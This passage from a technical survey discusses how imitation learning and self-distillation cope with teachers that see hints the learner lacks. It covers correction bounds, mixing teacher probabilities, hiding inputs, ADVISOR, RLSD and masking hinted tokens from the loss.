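Choudhury and Sodhi give a bound that separates the part of the problem that more correction can solve from the part that it can't:

$$\frac{J(\pi)}{T}\ \ge\ \frac{J(\pi_E)}{T}-H\,\big(\epsilon+\gamma(N)\big)$$

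The left side is the learner's average reward per step over $T$ steps, and $J(\pi_E)/T$ is the expert's. $H$ reflects how much reward the learner loses in recovering from a mistake. The term $\gamma(N)$ shrinks as the number of rounds $N$ grows, but $\epsilon$, the average gap between the informed expert's choices and those of the best policy without the information, stays the same. If the expert earns 1 per step, $H$ is 0.5 and $\epsilon$ is 0.8, the guarantee can never exceed 0.6, however many corrections the expert makes. The learner may do better than the bound, so the proof doesn't show that correction must fail. But the fall from 65.7% to 5.22% shows that correction can do serious harm, since those corrections were to the student's own attempts.

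Showing a teacher less can also lower the student's performance. Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Absolute Imitation*, compared two teachers in self-distillation with Qwen2.5-7B. One saw the complete solution, and the other saw only the first half, without the final answer. Across seven tests of mathematics, programming, science and medicine, students of the first teacher averaged 67.9 and students of the second averaged 65.2.

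Zhang's method combines the two teachers' probabilities for each token:

$$\log q_\lambda=\log q_{\text{half}}+\lambda\,(\log q_{\text{full}}-\log q_{\text{half}})-C$$

$C$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose there are two possible next tokens, and the half-informed teacher gives one of them a probability of 10% while the fully informed teacher gives it 90%. With $\lambda=0.6$, the student's target for that token is 61%.

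The combination averaged 70.3, which may be slightly inflated because its two mathematics scores match the best results from different values of $\lambda$. Using either value for both tests would give an average just under 70, which is still the highest.

At the end of training, the fully informed teacher's student produced 23 shortcuts, such as appeals to an unseen solution, and the combined method's student produced 18. Some shortcuts may remain because both teachers' prompts introduce their material as an example response. If both teachers give a phrase about that example the same probability, the difference between the two probabilities is zero, and the phrase stays in the student's target at roughly its original strength.

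### Removing inputs from the learner

When the hint is part of the learner's input, the trainer can hide it in some of the training examples. In the dashboard example, the light alone predicts the expert's action in all 1,000 frames, and the road view alone predicts it in 95% of them. If the trainer sets the light to "off" in a random half of the frames, about 50 of the 100 braking frames will show an unlit light, and a policy that reads only the light will also be right about 95% of the time. A policy that brakes when the light is on and otherwise checks the road can do better than either, so learning to use the road view now reduces training error.

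Randomly hiding the light during training prepares the policy for a missing light, but not for one that still works. When the light is on in the training data, it still predicts braking perfectly. Once the policy brakes for a pedestrian, its own braking turns the light on, and it may keep braking after the pedestrian has gone. Randomly hiding an input therefore suits hints that will disappear at test time. An input that remains but changes its meaning, like the copycat's last action, has to be removed entirely.

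de Haan and colleagues search for the inputs to remove. They first train one network on randomly chosen subsets of the inputs. The network also receives a list of which inputs are hidden, so it can tell a hidden light from an unlit one. With 30 inputs there are about a billion subsets, far too many to try, so the search gives each input a weight and updates the weights after every trial:

1. Choose a subset at random, favouring inputs with high weights.
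2. Run the policy for an episode with only those inputs, and record its total reward.
3. Refit the weights by linear regression on all the episodes so far.

The search ends with the subset that has the highest predicted reward under the weights. It takes few trials because it estimates only 30 numbers. But the regression assumes that each input adds or subtracts a fixed amount of reward, regardless of which other inputs are included. Two cameras with the same view would break this assumption, because removing one would not reduce the reward but removing both would reduce it sharply.

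The other version asks an expert instead of using reward. It runs a blend of all the candidate policies and finds the situations where they disagree most. The expert says what to do in those situations, and the search picks the subset whose policy agrees best with the expert. De Haan and colleagues report that this needed far fewer questions than DAgger, because the answers are only used to choose between existing policies. Both versions did significantly better than random hiding alone, which in effect uses the whole blend instead of selecting one subset.

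The method needs inputs that it can switch on and off separately, so camera images must first be divided into meaningful parts. It can't help if the expert acted on information that was never in the learner's input.

A trainer can also withdraw a hint in stages, for example by showing a complete solution, then its first half, then its first line, and finally the question alone. The early stages produce successes on problems the model can't yet solve without help, and the last stage trains it under the conditions it will face in use. The schedule should depend on how well the model is doing. If success drops to zero when the hint gets shorter, reinforcement learning has nothing to reinforce, and the model may never get past that stage.

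It also matters what the trainer withdraws. One imitation method that Weihs and colleagues tested gradually handed control from the expert to the learner, but the expert still gave advice based on what it knew. None of the pure imitation methods solved the four-door room. Expert dropout, described earlier, removes the information itself.

### Changing what the learner is rewarded for

Weihs and colleagues' own method, ADVISOR, decides in each situation whether to imitate the expert or to learn from reward. An additional output of the network trains purely by imitation, to show how well a learner with this view can predict the expert. The loss is

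$$w\cdot L_{\text{imitation}}+(1-w)\cdot L_{\text{reward}},\qquad w=e^{-\alpha d}$$

where $d$ is the KL divergence between the expert's action and this prediction, and $\alpha$ controls how quickly imitation gives way to reward. If the expert always takes one definite action and the additional output gives it probability $p$, the weight is simply $p^{\alpha}$. Take $\alpha=4$. An action that the learner can predict with 99% confidence gets an imitation weight of 0.96. The choice between three equally likely doors gets 0.01, so reward almost entirely determines what the agent learns there.

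This explains why ADVISOR stops copying the expert's choice of door, but not how it finds the safe door's ten-digit code, which reinforcement learning alone almost never found. The expert probably supplied the next digit whenever the agent stood at door 1. The code never changes, so the learner can imitate that advice even though it can't imitate the choice of door.

On the dark grid with a light switch, ADVISOR scored 0.45, compared with 0.11 for imitation and 0.05 for reinforcement learning. In a realistic simulator, it reached a given position in 88.2% of trials, compared with 79.0% for reinforcement learning and 78.2% for a fixed mixture of imitation and reward. When the task was to find an object of a given type, ADVISOR learned faster but finished slightly below reinforcement learning, at 29.9% compared with 31.6%.

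ADVISOR needs a reward that the agent can find. The weight it gives to imitation also depends on how predictable the expert is, not on how much a mistake would matter. Suppose an expert crosses a bridge in 99 episodes out of 100 and takes a detour in the other because it knows the bridge is out. The 99 ordinary episodes train the agent almost entirely to cross, so the penalty for crossing in the remaining episode has to be large enough to outweigh that training.

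For language models, Yang and colleagues propose RLSD, in which the reward determines whether training makes an attempt more or less likely, and the informed teacher only adjusts how much each token counts. In a successful attempt, each token's weight starts from $P_T/P_S$, its probability with the extra information divided by its probability without it. In a failed attempt, the weight starts from the inverse, $P_S/P_T$. The method limits the weight to between 0.8 and 1.2, then averages it with 1, which gives a range of 0.9 to 1.1 at the start of training. If the teacher gives a token twice the probability that the student does, that token gets 10% more credit in a successful attempt and 10% less blame in a failed one. Plain self-distillation would raise the token's probability in both cases.

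| Training of Qwen3-VL-8B | Average on five tests |
|---|---|
| None | 51.49 |
| Plain self-distillation | 52.49 |
| Reinforcement learning plus a self-distillation loss | 52.91 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.86 |
| RLSD | 56.18 |

Adding the ordinary self-distillation loss to reinforcement learning made the results worse, while RLSD, which uses the teacher only to adjust the size of the updates, improved them. RLSD and plain self-distillation also differed in other ways, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of how the teacher is used. Plain self-distillation had a learning rate ten times higher, and its teacher saw a full solution, while RLSD's teacher saw only the final answer.

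The closer comparison is with reinforcement learning, and the 2.3-point gain over it is surprisingly large for so small a change. The teacher's influence starts at no more than 10% per token and falls to zero over the first 50 of 200 steps. The result comes from one model, so repeated runs and tests on other models would be useful. RLSD works only where a program can check the answers.

Yang and colleagues' claim that this design makes leakage structurally impossible is too strong, because giving some tokens more weight than others still changes the overall direction of an update. But the teacher can no longer introduce a phrase that the student never writes. If the student writes "the reference solution says" in an attempt that happens to succeed, the reward itself reinforces the phrase, and the teacher may reinforce it slightly more.

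Another option is to leave the first tokens of a hinted demonstration out of the loss. If the answer $y$ has $T$ tokens and the trainer masks the first $k$, the learner minimises

$$-\sum_{t=k+1}^{T}\log \pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Masking the start of an answer makes sense when the hint mainly determines how the answer begins. For example, a coding agent may open `tax/regions.py` because of a hint, then repair it in a way that anyone reading the file could follow. Masking the first action trains the agent on the repair without teaching it to guess the file, but some other part of training has to teach it how to search for the file. A fixed $k$ also misses later choices that depend on the hint, such as which function to edit. Masking the steps that a reviewer has marked as unexplained would be more precise.

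The learner still reads masked tokens, however, when it predicts later ones. If the first line of a demonstration states the answer, masking that line avoids training the learner to state the answer before working it out, but every later step still trains it to reason with the answer in view. At test time the learner has to write its own first line, and the answer won't be there. Deleting the line from the demonstration avoids this problem, if the rest still makes sense without it.
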